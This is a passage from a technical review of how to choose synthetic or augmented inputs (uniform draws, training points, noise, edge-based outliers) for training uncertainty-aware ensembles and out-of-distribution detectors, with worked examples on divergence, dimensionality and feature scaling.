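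*Information Theory for Expectation Measures* (2025) restates the coding result in a way that makes the practitioner's implied beliefs easier to see. Minimising the greatest average code length is the same as minimising the mean code length under a particular weighting of the candidates. In Theorem 1, this weighting treats all single inputs as equally likely. A practitioner who chooses the uniform Q to guard against every P_out therefore makes the same choice as one who believes that all inputs are equally likely. Few people would believe that about real inputs. Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor reject worst-case reasoning, and warn that it has its own problems.

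### When the practitioner can rule something out

If only K of the N inputs are possible, the best Q is uniform over those K, and its worst-case divergence is log K nats. Spreading Q over all N adds log(N/K) nats. Jain and colleagues represent each DNA base by four binary features, exactly one of which is 1. Eight bases give 32 features and about 4.3 billion combinations, but only 65,536 of these are valid sequences, even counting reverse complements separately. Uniform sampling over all combinations would produce a valid sequence about once in 65,536 draws. The divergence from any single valid sequence would be 22.2 nats, compared with 11.1 for uniform sampling over valid sequences.

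The best Q may not be uniform if the practitioner knows more than which inputs are possible. Suppose future inputs will either all be A or be split equally between B and C. The best Q then gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each, so it is 0.69 nats from both candidate distributions. The uniform Q is 1.10 nats from the first and 0.41 nats from the second.

In Topsøe's game, the solution for the same two candidates and their mixtures is again the uniform distribution. Average code length equals KL(P_out||Q) plus the entropy of P_out, so it also counts the randomness of B and C, which no choice of Q can remove. KL divergence omits this entropy, so it is the better criterion for choosing augmented inputs.

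*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the same idea to an agent that practises before it knows its task. Training brings the agent's average state distribution as close as possible to the state distribution of the skill furthest from it. The paper argues that this average is a good starting point for learning an unknown task. The average need not be uniform over all states, because the agent's skills may reach some states more easily than others.

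Knowing that P_out stays near P_in changes the answer further. Grünwald and Dawid mention the problem of guarding against every distribution in a neighbourhood of a reference distribution, and say the solution may be hard to describe in general. One can compute it for three inputs, A, B and C. Let P_in produce A and B equally often and never C. Suppose at least 80% of future inputs follow P_in and the rest can be anything. The best Q gives A and B about 46.5% each and C only 7%. Its worst case is 0.09 nats, compared with 0.43 for the uniform Q.

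In some cases the training distribution, P_in, can be used instead of the uniform distribution. If no possible P_out makes any input more than twice as likely as it is under P_in, then P_in is within log 2, or 0.69 nats, of every possible P_out.

### Training points and the direction of the divergence

MOD-in draws its augmented inputs only from the training inputs. Its Q gives zero probability to everything else, so the divergence is infinite for any P_out that can produce a new input. This fits Jain and colleagues' concern that rewarding disagreement only at the training inputs may not control the ensemble far from them.

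However, the divergence is infinite whether P_out produces new inputs always or once in a million times, so an infinite value is a poor measure of how bad the problem is. With continuous features, even P_in has an infinite divergence from a sample of its own points, because a density gives zero probability to any finite set. The criterion therefore can't distinguish a good set of training points from a bad one, although adding a small uniform component to Q would make the divergence finite.

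Whether the divergence is infinite also depends on its direction. KL(P_out||Q) is large when P_out often produces inputs that Q rarely does. The reverse, KL(Q||P_out), is large when Q covers inputs that P_out rarely produces. An opponent who can choose any P_out can always give zero probability to something that Q covers, so the reverse divergence is infinite for every Q and gives no reason to prefer the uniform one. If P_out must have a positive minimum density, the reverse divergence stays finite, and the uniform Q is again the best by symmetry.

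The direction in Theorem 1 suits MOD because the ensemble may remain overconfident in a region without augmented inputs, while an augmented input that never occurs in use mostly wastes some computation.

### From distributions to the model's behaviour

Theorem 1 compares distributions of inputs and says nothing about what a model does with them. To connect the two, let g(x) be any quantity that is never negative, such as 1 where the model fails and 0 where it doesn't. Its average under P_out equals the average of g(x) × p(x)/q(x) under Q, which is the identity that importance sampling uses. If the density ratio p(x)/q(x) is never larger than C, then

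average of g under P_out ≤ C × average of g under Q.

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of uniform draws, and P_out is uniform on 1% of the region. The density ratio is 100 in that part and zero elsewhere, so the model fails on at most 10% of inputs from P_out. The rate is exactly 10% if all the model's failures lie in that part. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% under any such P_out, the failure rate on uniform draws would have to be 0.01% or less.

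A limit on the KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee than a limit on the density ratio. If the failure rate is x under Q and the divergence is at most δ, then the highest possible failure rate under P_out is the number y above x that solves

y log(y/x) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − x)) = δ,

or 100% if δ is too large for a solution. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses this equation to find the worst-case probability of an event. The table compares the two guarantees for a model that fails on 0.1% of uniform draws.

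| Part of the region that P_out covers uniformly | Density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Highest failure rate, given the density ratio | Highest failure rate, given only the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.69 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 10% | 10 | 2.30 | 1% | 43% |
| 1% | 100 | 4.61 | 10% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.91 | 100% | 100% |

The last column is so high because a distribution can have a small overall divergence from Q and still be much denser than Q in a few places. To reach 17% in the first row, P_out would have to be about 165 times as dense as Q where the model fails, and slightly less dense than Q everywhere else.

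In the setting of Theorem 1, where P_out can be any distribution, neither guarantee is useful. If the model fails on one of the 32,000 DNA sequences, its failure rate is 0.003% under uniform draws and 100% under a P_out that always produces that sequence. A useful guarantee requires a limit on how concentrated P_out can be. If the density of P_out never exceeds b, the density ratio for the uniform Q is at most bv, which is 5 in the earlier example. Any other Q would have a larger worst-case ratio, so the uniform distribution is also the best choice by this criterion.

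Van Erven and Harremoës treat the logarithm of the largest density ratio as a divergence. For a finite set of inputs and a given set of candidates for P_out, the best Q by that measure is the Shtarkov distribution, which gives each input a probability proportional to the highest that any candidate gives it. In the example where at least 80% of inputs still follow P_in, those highest values are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 for A, B and C. Dividing by their sum gives 43%, 43% and 14%, which is a mixture of P_in and the uniform distribution. The density ratio is then at most 1.4, compared with 1.8 for the uniform Q.

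The same bound applies to MOD if g(x) measures how far the ensemble disagreement falls short of its maximum, which is 0.25 for outputs between 0 and 1. Suppose training raises the average disagreement under uniform draws to 0.24, an average shortfall of 0.01. If P_out is uniform over a tenth of the region, its average shortfall is at most 0.1, so its average disagreement is at least 0.15. If P_out is uniform over 4% of the region, the bound allows a shortfall of 0.25, which means no disagreement. So an average close to the maximum doesn't rule out complete uncertainty collapse in a small part of the region.

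The opponent in Theorem 1 chooses P_out based only on Q, but the most damaging P_out depends on where the models agree. Jain and colleagues address this with a variant, MOD-Adv, which replaces the average disagreement in the objective with the lowest disagreement at any input. In practice, it draws uniform points, moves each one step in the direction that lowers the disagreement, and then rewards disagreement at the new positions. The extra step can double the computing time, and they used it only for regression with continuous features. A single step also can't move a point very far, so MOD-Adv still needs uniform draws that land near inputs where the ensemble is overconfident.

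## Choosing the region, its units and the effect of many features

Theorem 1 takes the bounded region as given, but in practice someone has to choose it. The region and units determine where the augmented inputs fall. With many features, even a sensible region is so large that almost no augmented inputs fall near the training data.

### Setting the limits

Some features have limits that follow from their meaning. A percentage lies between 0 and 100, and a DNA base is one of four. Most features have no such limits, so practitioners usually set limits using the training data.

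*Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) surveys methods of making synthetic points for training or tuning outlier detectors. The most common is to draw uniformly from a box. Some researchers use each feature's smallest and largest observed values as the limits, and others extend them by 10% or 20%. *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (Sipple, 2020) normalises the data and adds a margin of 0.05 at each end of every feature's range. If normalising means scaling each feature to between 0 and 1, each edge of the box has length 1.1.

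The observed range depends only on the smallest and largest values in the data. Suppose a sensor normally reads between 15 and 30 degrees, but one record contains −999, a common code for a missing value. The range then runs from −999 to 30, and only 1.5% of uniform draws fall between 15 and 30. The range can also be too narrow. If all the data come from one summer, adding a 10% margin to the range probably won't reach winter temperatures.

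MOD does not reward disagreement on inputs outside the box, so the ensemble's uncertainty there depends on how the networks happen to extrapolate. A simple precaution is to flag any feature of a new input that falls outside the box's limits.

Wider limits cover more inputs but spread the draws more thinly. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, note that with 10 features, a box with edges 10% longer than the data's has 2.6 times the volume. For 20 features they give a factor of more than 3,000, but the correct figure is 6.7. A factor of 3,000 would require edges 50% longer.

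Tax and Duin also object that many uniform draws land in the corners of the box, far from the data, and propose drawing from a sphere around the data instead. They draw a point from a normal distribution, which gives a random direction, and then rescale its distance from the centre. To make the draws uniform within the sphere, they set that distance to the sphere's radius times the dth root of a uniform random number between 0 and 1, where d is the number of features.

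The shape of the data determines whether the sphere is smaller than the box. A sphere that just touches the sides of a cube fills 79% of it with 2 features and 0.25% with 10, so a sphere fits a round cloud of data much more tightly. If the data reach the corners of the cube, the sphere has to contain them, and with 10 features its volume is 249 times the cube's.

### What the draws look like

For a table of continuous features, each augmented input is a row of independent random numbers, one within each feature's limits. If a feature's range is divided into 100 equal intervals, 100 such draws leave about 37 of them empty by chance. A Latin hypercube design avoids these gaps by placing exactly one point in each interval of every feature. Steinbuss and Böhm found that using this design gave outlier detection comparable to that of methods designed for the purpose. The design spreads points evenly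 along each feature separately, but 100 points still cannot cover every combination of intervals across many features.

For the DNA sequences of Jain and colleagues, uniform sampling means choosing one of the four bases with equal probability at each of the eight positions, so there are no limits to guess. Some kinds of sequence are still uncommon among uniform draws. One out-of-distribution test set contains the sequences in which more than 80% of the bases (at least seven of the eight) are G or C, and only 3.5% of uniform draws meet this condition.

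Images are harder, because an image whose pixel values are independent uniform numbers looks like television static. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average of that many uniform numbers has a standard deviation of 0.005, so practically every draw has an average brightness between 0.48 and 0.52. The region contains dark photographs, but uniform sampling will practically never produce one. Jain and colleagues also applied MOD to photographs of faces, and they leave better augmented inputs for structured data to future work.

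Independent draws also ignore relations between features. In Sipple's data from climate-control devices, the room temperature is normal if it lies between a heating setpoint and a higher cooling setpoint. If all three features have the same limits, independent draws put them in the normal order one time in six. This is useful for an anomaly detector, because a broken relation is one of the faults it should find. But a draw with the heating setpoint above the cooling setpoint is of little use for MOD if the device cannot be set that way.

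When the practitioner knows such a rule, the simplest solution is to discard draws that break it. The remaining draws are uniform over the permitted part of the box. This takes a lot of computation when few draws comply, but there is sometimes a shortcut. For example, sorting the three temperatures gives the same distribution as discarding the draws in the wrong order. If one feature is an exact function of others, such as a body-mass index computed from height and weight, a uniform draw satisfies the formula with probability zero. The practitioner should instead draw height and weight and compute the index from them.

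Values drawn for whole-number features also need rounding. Sipple's data include the hour of the day as an integer, and a continuous draw might give an hour of 13.7. A flexible classifier could then separate real from artificial points by the decimals alone.

### How the units change the distribution

Suppose a feature runs from 1 to 1,000. Draws over this range can be uniform in the feature itself or in its logarithm. In the first case, 90% of the draws exceed 100 and fewer than 1% are below 10. In the second, a third exceed 100 and a third are below 10.

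Changing from metres to kilometres, or from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not affect uniform sampling, because equal steps stay equal. Conversions that make equal steps unequal do affect it, even familiar ones. For example, if cars use between 4 and 20 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres, half of the uniform draws are above 12 litres. In kilometres per litre, the same range is 5 to 25, and only a sixth of uniform draws correspond to more than 12 litres per 100 kilometres.

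Categories have the same problem. With the categories "car" and "bicycle", half of the uniform draws are cars. If the practitioner splits cars into petrol, diesel and electric, the share rises to three quarters.

Theorem 1 does not determine which units to use for continuous features, because the same limits on the density of P_out allow different opponents on different scales. The uniform distribution on each scale is the best choice only against the opponents allowed on that scale.

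The choice also changes the effect of MOD's penalty weight, gamma. On the feature from 1 to 1,000, the logarithmic distribution is about 72 times as dense as the ordinary one at x = 2 and about a seventh as dense at x = 1,000. Switching to the logarithm at the same gamma therefore makes the reward for disagreement about 72 times as strong near x = 2.

It is reasonable to sample each feature uniformly on the scale where equal steps have roughly equal effects on the output. For example, if each doubling of a dose has about the same effect, it is better to sample the logarithm of the dose uniformly than the dose itself. It also makes sense to give the network the feature on that scale, because the network's smoothness is relative to the inputs it receives.

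### Uniform sampling in a learned feature space

Because uniform pixels produce only static, one can instead draw uniformly from the features that a trained network computes from an image. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, do this with the outputs of the layer just before the final classification. For each batch of training images, the procedure is as follows:

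1. Compute the features of the images with the trained classifier, which stays unchanged.
2. Find the smallest and largest value of each feature in the batch, and use them as the limits of a box.
3. Draw points uniformly from this box and give each a random class label.
4. Train a second network, the discriminator, to accept real features with their correct labels and reject the artificial pairs.

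For each new image, the system multiplies the classifier's confidence by the discriminator's score and flags the image if the product is low.

Pei and colleagues give two main reasons for uniform sampling. Features of familiar images lie densely in a few narrow parts of the space, so most uniform draws fall outside them. Uniform sampling also requires no assumption about the shape of those parts. They compare it with fitting a normal distribution to each class and treating low-density regions as out-of-distribution. Their plots of networks with two or three features show clusters that are far from normally distributed. With many features, estimating such a distribution accurately is also difficult and resource-intensive.

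They compared the two methods on familiar and unfamiliar photographs using the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. With 2 features, uniform sampling reached 96.5% and the normal distribution 94.3%. With 512 features, both reached 98.1%, and with 1,024 they reached 98.8% and 98.5%. Uniform sampling was clearly better only with few features, and the small differences with many features may be due to chance.

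An artificial point can land among real features and get the right label by chance, in which case the discriminator learns to reject a correct pair. To limit this effect, Pei and colleagues multiplied the loss on artificial points by 0.7, the best of the five values they tried.

Pei and colleagues also call the uniform points "trivial" and do not rely on them alone. A generator learns to produce realistic features, and a further step moves these features to lower the discriminator's score, which gives harder examples near the edge of the real features. The full method's good results therefore don't show that uniform points would be enough. They sampled raw inputs uniformly only in a toy problem with two features.

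Sampling learned features has other limits. If the network gives an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, sampling in feature space cannot help separate them. Some points in the box may correspond to no possible image. An unfamiliar image can also have features outside the box, which is small because its limits come from a single batch. If 512 features were independent and uniform, the box from a batch of 64 images would cover about 97% of each feature's range on average, but only a ten-millionth of the total volume.

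### Volume and distance with many features

Suppose there are d features, each with limits 0 and 1, and the training data fill a smaller cube with sides of length 0.5. A uniform draw lands in the data cube only if every feature falls within the data's range, so the probability is 0.5^d. The immediate surroundings are the shell between the data cube and a cube of side 0.6 with the same centre, which adds a margin of 10% of the data's range at each end. A draw lands in the shell with probability 0.6^d − 0.5^d.

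| Features | Inside the data cube | In the shell | Further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 11% | 64% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.7% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.004% | 99.996% |
| 50 | about 1 in 10^15 | about 8 in a trillion | almost 100% |

With shares this small, few or no draws in a real training run would land in the shell. Jain and colleagues, for example, trained on 2,000 face images for at most 30 passes, which would give at most 60,000 augmented inputs at one per image in each pass. In the cube example, about 300 of 60,000 draws would land in the shell with 10 features, and about 2 with 20. With 50 features, it would take over 100 billion draws to expect even one there.

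*Curse of Dimensionality in the Application of Pivot-based Indexes* (Volnyansky, 2009), a thesis on searching large databases, describes the same effect in terms of side lengths. A cube that contains 1% of the volume of a unit cube has sides of 0.1 with 2 features, but 0.79 with 20. With many features, a neighbourhood large enough to receive a reasonable number of draws therefore covers most of each feature's range.

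With many features, almost every uniform draw also has an extreme value in at least one of them. The probability that at least one feature lies within 0.05 of a limit is 19% with 2 features, 65% with 10 and 99.5% with 50.

Distances between random points become nearly equal as the number of features, d, grows. Let X and Y be two independent uniform draws of one feature from [0, 1]. Each has a variance of 1/12 and their means are equal, so the average of (X − Y)² is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. Summing over all d features gives a mean squared distance of d/6.

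The average of (X − Y)⁴ is 1/15, so the variance of (X − Y)² is 1/15 − 1/36 = 7/180. For d features, the standard deviation of the squared distance is √(7d/180). Dividing this by the mean, d/6, gives a relative spread of about 1.18/√d, which is 37% with 10 features, 17% with 50 and under 4% with 1,000.

The mean distance between two uniform random points in the cube is about √(d/6). Volnyansky gives it as about √(d/3), which is the typical distance from a uniform point to a corner.

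Training points are closer to each other than to the uniform draws. If the data cube lies in the middle of the region, the mean squared distance is d/24 between two training points and 5d/48, or 2.5 times as much, between a uniform draw and a training point. With 50 features, these averages are 2.1 and 5.2, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.8, so the two sets of squared distances hardly overlap. The draws are all about equally far from the data, so weighting them by distance, as one variant of MOD does, would change little here.

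### Clean negatives and empty surroundings

Sipple treats it as an advantage that uniform draws rarely land among the data. The method labels observed data normal and uniform points anomalous, then trains a classifier to separate them. A uniform point that lands in the normal region gets the wrong label. Sipple's first proposition is that the probability of this error falls exponentially to zero as features are added, whatever the shape of the normal region.

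The proof considers the worst case, in which normal inputs fill the whole box between the smallest and largest observed values. Let Δu be the length of a feature's observed range and Δv its length with the margins added. The probability that a uniform draw lands in the normal region is then the product of Δu/Δv over all features. The paper gives the ratio as Δv/Δu, which would make the probability greater than one. With the ratio corrected, the argument works, provided that the margins do not become negligible compared with the ranges as features are added.

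The guarantee is weak for moderate numbers of features. If each edge of the sampling region is 1.1 times the feature's range, the bound is 68% for 4 features, 39% for 10 and 3% for 36. Sipple's benchmark datasets have between 4 and 36 features. If the labels are clean for the datasets with the fewest features, it is because normal inputs fill only a small part of their box.

MOD similarly benefits from having many features. In the simplified case with squared error and fully flexible models, the largest harmless gamma is the density ratio p/q. Inside the data cube this ratio is 2^d, which is 4 with 2 features and 1,024 with 10. With many features, almost all the reward applies far from the data, so it hardly interferes with minimizing the training loss.

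But uniform sampling also draws almost no points near the data. Suppose that with 50 features, a detector accepts everything in the cube of side 0.6 as normal. It accepts about 9,000 times the volume that the data occupy, yet it is wrong on only 8 in a trillion uniform points. Training on such points would do almost nothing to tighten its boundary, and testing on them would make it look almost perfect.

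Steinbuss and Böhm also distinguish artificial outliers by their distance from the data. An outlier far from the data is trivial to classify and may even pull the boundary away from the data, while one just outside the data helps to place the boundary correctly. They add that when there are many features, including many unhelpful points soon takes a great deal of computation. But placing points only near the data requires an assumption about where outliers occur, which uniform sampling avoids.

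One compromise is to take half of the draws from the full region and half from the cube of side 0.6. The density is then at least half the uniform density everywhere, so the divergence from any P_out is at most log 2 (0.69 nats) larger than under purely uniform sampling. With 50 features, about half of all draws land in the shell, where purely uniform sampling puts practically none.

### Data with few effective dimensions

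The cube example assumes that the data vary independently along every feature, but real features are often strongly related. Volnyansky describes a measure of intrinsic dimension that divides the square of the mean distance between points by twice the variance of that distance. It is 27.6 for uniform points with 20 features and 3.9 for a NASA dataset. Volnyansky also mentions that some researchers believe real datasets are almost never truly high-dimensional.

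When data have low intrinsic dimension, uniform points used as negatives are less likely to be mislabeled. Suppose ten thermometers in one room always agree to within a tenth of their range. Ten independent uniform draws over that range agree this closely only about 9 times in a billion, so wrong labels are far rarer than Sipple's bound suggests.

It also makes coverage worse. If the heating fails, all ten thermometers may give similar, unusually low readings. Uniform draws almost never produce such an input, even though the fault is a likely one. Similarly, drawing pixels uniformly produces images that look like static, while an unfamiliar photograph looks much more like a familiar one.

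Reducing the number of dimensions before sampling makes the region easier to cover. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Tax and Duin compressed 1,024 pixel values to about 30 numbers and still needed 100,000 artificial outliers for a reasonable estimate of the volume their detector accepted. Compression also hides anything unusual about an image that the 30 numbers do not capture.

The effect of many features also depends on how the model uses them. If its predictions depend on only 2 of 50 features, the relevant volumes are those for 2 features. In the cube example, 25% of the draws then have both values within the data's range, and 11% fall in the shell. But if the predictions depend on the average of all 50 features, the draws cover only a very narrow interval of that average, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.04.

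When models are smooth, draws far from the data can also affect their predictions closer to it. With 50 features, a uniform draw typically lies about 0.72 from the nearest point of the data cube, while a point in the shell lies about 0.08 from it. Suppose the models all predict 0.5 at the edge of the data, and some must move to 0 and others to 1 to disagree as much as possible.

If no prediction can change by more than 0.5 per unit of distance, the models need a distance of 1 to disagree completely, so they have to start separating at the edge of the data to disagree as much as possible at a typical draw. They then disagree somewhat in the shell too, although no draws land there. If predictions can change by 1 per unit, a distance of 0.5 is enough. The models can then agree up to 0.22 from the data, well beyond a typical point in the shell, and still disagree completely at a typical draw.

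## Drawing the points from the training data instead, or from both

With many features, uniform draws almost never land near the training data. Data-based augmentation produces inputs near the training data by reusing the training inputs or altering them. It usually doesn't require upper and lower limits for each feature, but it assumes that future inputs will be close to past ones. The methods differ mainly in how far the augmented inputs are from the training data and in which direction.

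### The training points themselves

MOD-in keeps MOD's loss but draws its augmented inputs from the training examples, each with equal probability. Jain and colleagues compared it with a negative correlation penalty, which adds this term to the loss at each training input:

Σ_m (μ_m − μ̄) × Σ_{m′≠m} (μ_m′ − μ̄).

Here μ̄ is the ensemble mean, and the inner sum runs over every network except m. Because the deviations from the mean add up to zero, the inner sum is −(μ_m − μ̄), and the whole term is −M times the ensemble disagreement. For predictions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the deviations are −0.35, −0.15, 0.15 and 0.35, so the term is −0.29, or −4 × 0.0725. The penalty therefore rewards disagreement as MOD-in does, but with M times the weight. If the two get different scores in an experiment, the cause must be the values of gamma, the batches, the implementation or chance.

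For MOD-in, q equals p in the pointwise formula, so with squared error the threshold is gamma = 1 at every training input, regardless of how many neighbours it has. Fully flexible models agree at all the training inputs if gamma is below 1 and disagree at all of them if it is above 1. With uniform points, the models at least disagree first where data are sparse as gamma increases. Where there are no data, p and q are both zero, so MOD-in has no effect.

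With NLL, the threshold for small disagreements becomes 1/(2s²), where s² is the noise variance. It is 25 where the noise variance is 0.02 and 6.25 where it is 0.08. As gamma rises, MOD-in therefore damages the fit first where the outputs are noisiest. This happens even if that part of the region has plenty of data, in which case the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty should not be higher there.

MOD-in can still increase uncertainty away from the data, because real networks are smooth. With squared error, the total loss at a training input is proportional to (μ̄ − f)² + (1 − gamma)V, where V is the ensemble disagreement. At gamma = 0.9, the penalty on disagreement is a tenth of what it is without the reward, so differences between the models caused by their random starting weights last longer in training. These differences may grow with distance. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly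 from 0 to 4 and the models are straight lines that cross at x = 2. Their disagreement at x = 10 is then 48 times its average over the training inputs. But more flexible networks can differ at the training inputs and agree at x = 10, and MOD-in does not prevent this.

### Small adversarial steps

Adversarial training keeps the label of a training input x but replaces the input with

x′ = x + δ sign(∇_x L),

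where L is the network's loss at x. The sign is +1 or −1 for each feature, so every feature moves by δ in the direction that raises the loss. Jain and colleagues tried δ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

The old label can be badly wrong even after a small step. In Jain and colleagues' toy experiment, moving from x = 0 to x = 0.05 changes the true output by 0.28, which is twice the standard deviation of the noise if 0.02 is the noise variance. With discrete features, a small step can produce an invalid input. A step of 0.1 might change the code for a DNA base from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which does not represent any base.

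The method also differs from MOD in purpose. Every network learns the same label around each training point, so their predictions come to agree there. This can make the function smoother and improve its accuracy near the data.

### Added noise

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, also start from the training inputs, but they ask for uncertainty at the altered points. Each training step works as follows:

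1. Take a batch of training examples and add normally distributed noise to each input x, which gives x̃. For categorical features, switch some values at random instead.
2. Choose a wide target distribution for the output at x̃. They use a normal distribution centred on the original label y, with a variance σ_y² set in advance.
3. Add to the ordinary loss gamma times KL(target || prediction at x̃).

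The target sets a specific level of uncertainty, whereas MOD's reward keeps growing until the outputs reach their limits. The divergence from the target penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than excessive caution. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the network predicts the right mean. The divergence is 10.4 nats if the network's standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.32 nats if it is 1.

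The fit also changes gradually. Let p be the density of the training inputs at x and p̃ the density of the noisy inputs there. A fully flexible model would predict a blend of the true output distribution, weighted by p, and the wide target, weighted by gamma times p̃. As the training data thin out, the prediction moves toward the wide target without the jump that MOD shows at its threshold. But the target still has some influence in the middle of the data, where p̃ is about equal to p. With gamma at 0.1, a noise variance of 0.02 and a σ_y² of 0.25, it roughly doubles the predicted variance there, to 0.043.

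That calculation is for a network that predicts a single distribution. Hafner and colleagues mainly used a Bayesian network, which learns a distribution over some of its weights instead of fixed values. In that network, the divergence applies only to the uncertainty about the mean, so the network can still fit its noise estimate to the data.

They explain that they did not sample uniformly because, if the features have no limits, no uniform distribution exists over all inputs or over everything outside the training data. Sampling from a bounded region removes this problem. Their alternative rests on the hypothesis that if the model is uncertain near the boundary of the training data, the uncertainty will spread to everything beyond it. DENN, the ensemble method in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, relies on the same idea.

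The evidence for this hypothesis is fairly weak. Hafner and colleagues cite earlier work and their own experiments, chiefly a task with one feature in which the training data lie in two bands. In that task, the uncertainty only has to spread along a line. Their larger dataset, on flight delays, has eight features, but its test flights were just later than the training flights, a shift they describe as subtle. Two models that separate at the edge of the data can also cross again further out, and no training point would correct this.

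Where the noisy inputs land depends strongly on the number of features. If a single feature's training values are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 90% of the noisy inputs are still between 0 and 4, so most of the training for uncertainty applies where the model should be confident. With 10 such features, 65% of the noisy inputs leave the data's range in at least one feature, and with 50 features 99.5% do. The practitioner can control how far the inputs move, because noise with standard deviation σ in each of d features moves a point by about σ√d. Uniform draws also leave the data as features are added, but they land far away, and the practitioner can't adjust the distance without changing the sampling region.

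### Synthetic outliers near the edge

Adding noise to every training input wastes many points because they land in the interior of the data, so several methods for image classifiers first look for the edge. They work with the features a network computes from an image and train a detector to separate real features or images from artificial ones.

Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-parametric Outlier Synthesis*, proceed in these steps:

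1. Compute the features of the training images and scale each feature vector to length one.
2. For each image, measure the distance to its kth nearest neighbour among the training images. A large distance suggests that the image is near the edge.
3. Select the images with the largest distances and draw several points from a normal distribution around each.
4. From each group of points, keep the one whose own kth nearest training image is furthest away.
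5. Train a small network to tell the points that remain from real features.

They derive this by defining out-of-distribution inputs as those where the density of P_in is below a cut-off, chosen so that 5% of familiar inputs fall below it. The artificial outliers should then follow P_in restricted to this low-density part. One could draw points from an estimate of P_in and reject those with density above the cut-off, but that would reject about 19 out of 20, which starting from the edge avoids.

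This definition strongly assumes that P_out is concentrated just past the edge of the training distribution. If a single feature follows a normal distribution, the rarest 5% of inputs lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. Of these, only about 5% lie beyond 3 standard deviations and about 0.1% beyond 4. The noise in step 3 pushes the outliers only somewhat further. The detector therefore has to extrapolate for an input 20 standard deviations away, even though that input is clearly out of distribution.

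*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different edge, the boundary between a classifier's classes. It moves each image's features in small steps that raise the classifier's loss, using the same sign rule as adversarial training, and counts the steps until the predicted class changes. It then takes the 5% of features that need the fewest steps and moves them across the boundary and a few steps beyond it. A diffusion model, which generates pictures from a description, turns the resulting features into images. Liao and colleagues made 1,000 images per class, 100,000 in all, and trained the detector on them.

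The border between two familiar classes differs from the border of the training distribution. A picture halfway between a wolf and a dog lies near the border between those classes, while a picture of a circuit board may be far from every such border and still be unfamiliar. A feature pushed past a class border might also land among ordinary examples of the neighbouring class. BOOD is therefore best suited to cases where unfamiliar images resemble blends of the known classes.

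Liao and colleagues' own comparison suggests how much such assumptions matter. They measured how many unfamiliar images each detector accepted when it accepted 95% of the familiar ones. With ImageNet classes as the familiar images, BOOD accepted 18% of the photographs from a nature collection and 52% of the texture pictures. The method of Tao and colleagues accepted 54% and 9%, so neither way of choosing outliers was better for every kind of unfamiliar image.

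In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) focus mainly on how far synthetic outliers are from the data. Like Steinbuss and Böhm, they consider distant outliers trivial to detect, and they add that a model can't separate outliers from real data if the two are too close. They also object to earlier methods that draw outliers from a simple distribution, such as the normal, because real anomalies may have structure that it misses.

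Their method finds the directions in which the features vary most, sets aside enough of these to account for at least, say, 90% of the variance, and uses the remaining directions to build outliers. It starts at the centre of a class and moves along one of the low-variance directions, or along their average. It scores how unusual the resulting point is by dividing the point's squared distance from the centre in each direction by the variance in that direction and adding the results. It chooses how far to move at random, between the distances at which this score reaches the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores of held-out familiar examples.

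Outliers with scores between these percentiles can look different from the rarest familiar examples. For 50 normally distributed features, the percentiles are 67.5 and 76.2. A familiar example reaches such a score through moderate deviations in many directions, but an outlier that moves along only one direction must lie between 8.2 and 8.7 standard deviations from the centre to reach it.

The method also creates no outliers in high-variance directions. In the example of ten thermometers in one room, the low-variance directions are differences between the thermometers, so outliers in those directions resemble a broken thermometer. If the heating fails, all ten readings fall together, which is a change in a high-variance direction.

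### Coverage, realism and bias

All these methods depend on the training sample. Suppose the training data are summer temperatures between 15 and 30 degrees. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree produces almost no inputs below 10, so the augmented data come nowhere near a winter reading of −5. If the practitioner knows that temperatures can range from −20 to 40 and samples uniformly over that range, 58% of the draws fall below 15. Uniform sampling covers these missing conditions only if its limits come from knowledge of the problem.

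Bias in the sample also carries over. A group that makes up 1% of the training inputs receives about 1% of the points in MOD-in or noise-based augmentation, regardless of how common the group will be later. A method that selects the inputs with the most distant neighbours may instead choose most of a small group, because its members have few neighbours, and then surround the group with artificial outliers. The detector could learn to reject ordinary members of that group. Corrupted records also have distant neighbours, so the method may place some of its outliers around them.

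Synthetic points close to the training data give more detail about where the model should stop being confident. They are also the most likely to worsen the fit, because a smooth network's output can't change much between such a point and the nearest training example. With many features, uniform draws tend to land far from the data, so they are less likely to worsen the fit but give less detail about where confidence should end.

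More realistic points often take more computation to generate. A uniform draw takes almost none and an adversarial step needs one extra gradient, whereas BOOD needs a diffusion model and 100,000 generated images. The diffusion model also adds information from its own training images, so BOOD, unlike added noise, is not limited to the practitioner's data.

Sometimes real unlabelled inputs are available and can be used instead of synthetic ones. In *Robust Molecular Property Prediction via Densifying Scarce Labeled Data*, Kim, Willette and colleagues (2025) predict how strongly molecules act on a biological target. Measuring this is expensive, but large collections of unmeasured molecules exist. They call these unlabelled molecules context points. Of their 15 sets of molecules, they used three with large shifts between training and test data as prediction tasks and drew context points from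 the other 12, without using the labels.

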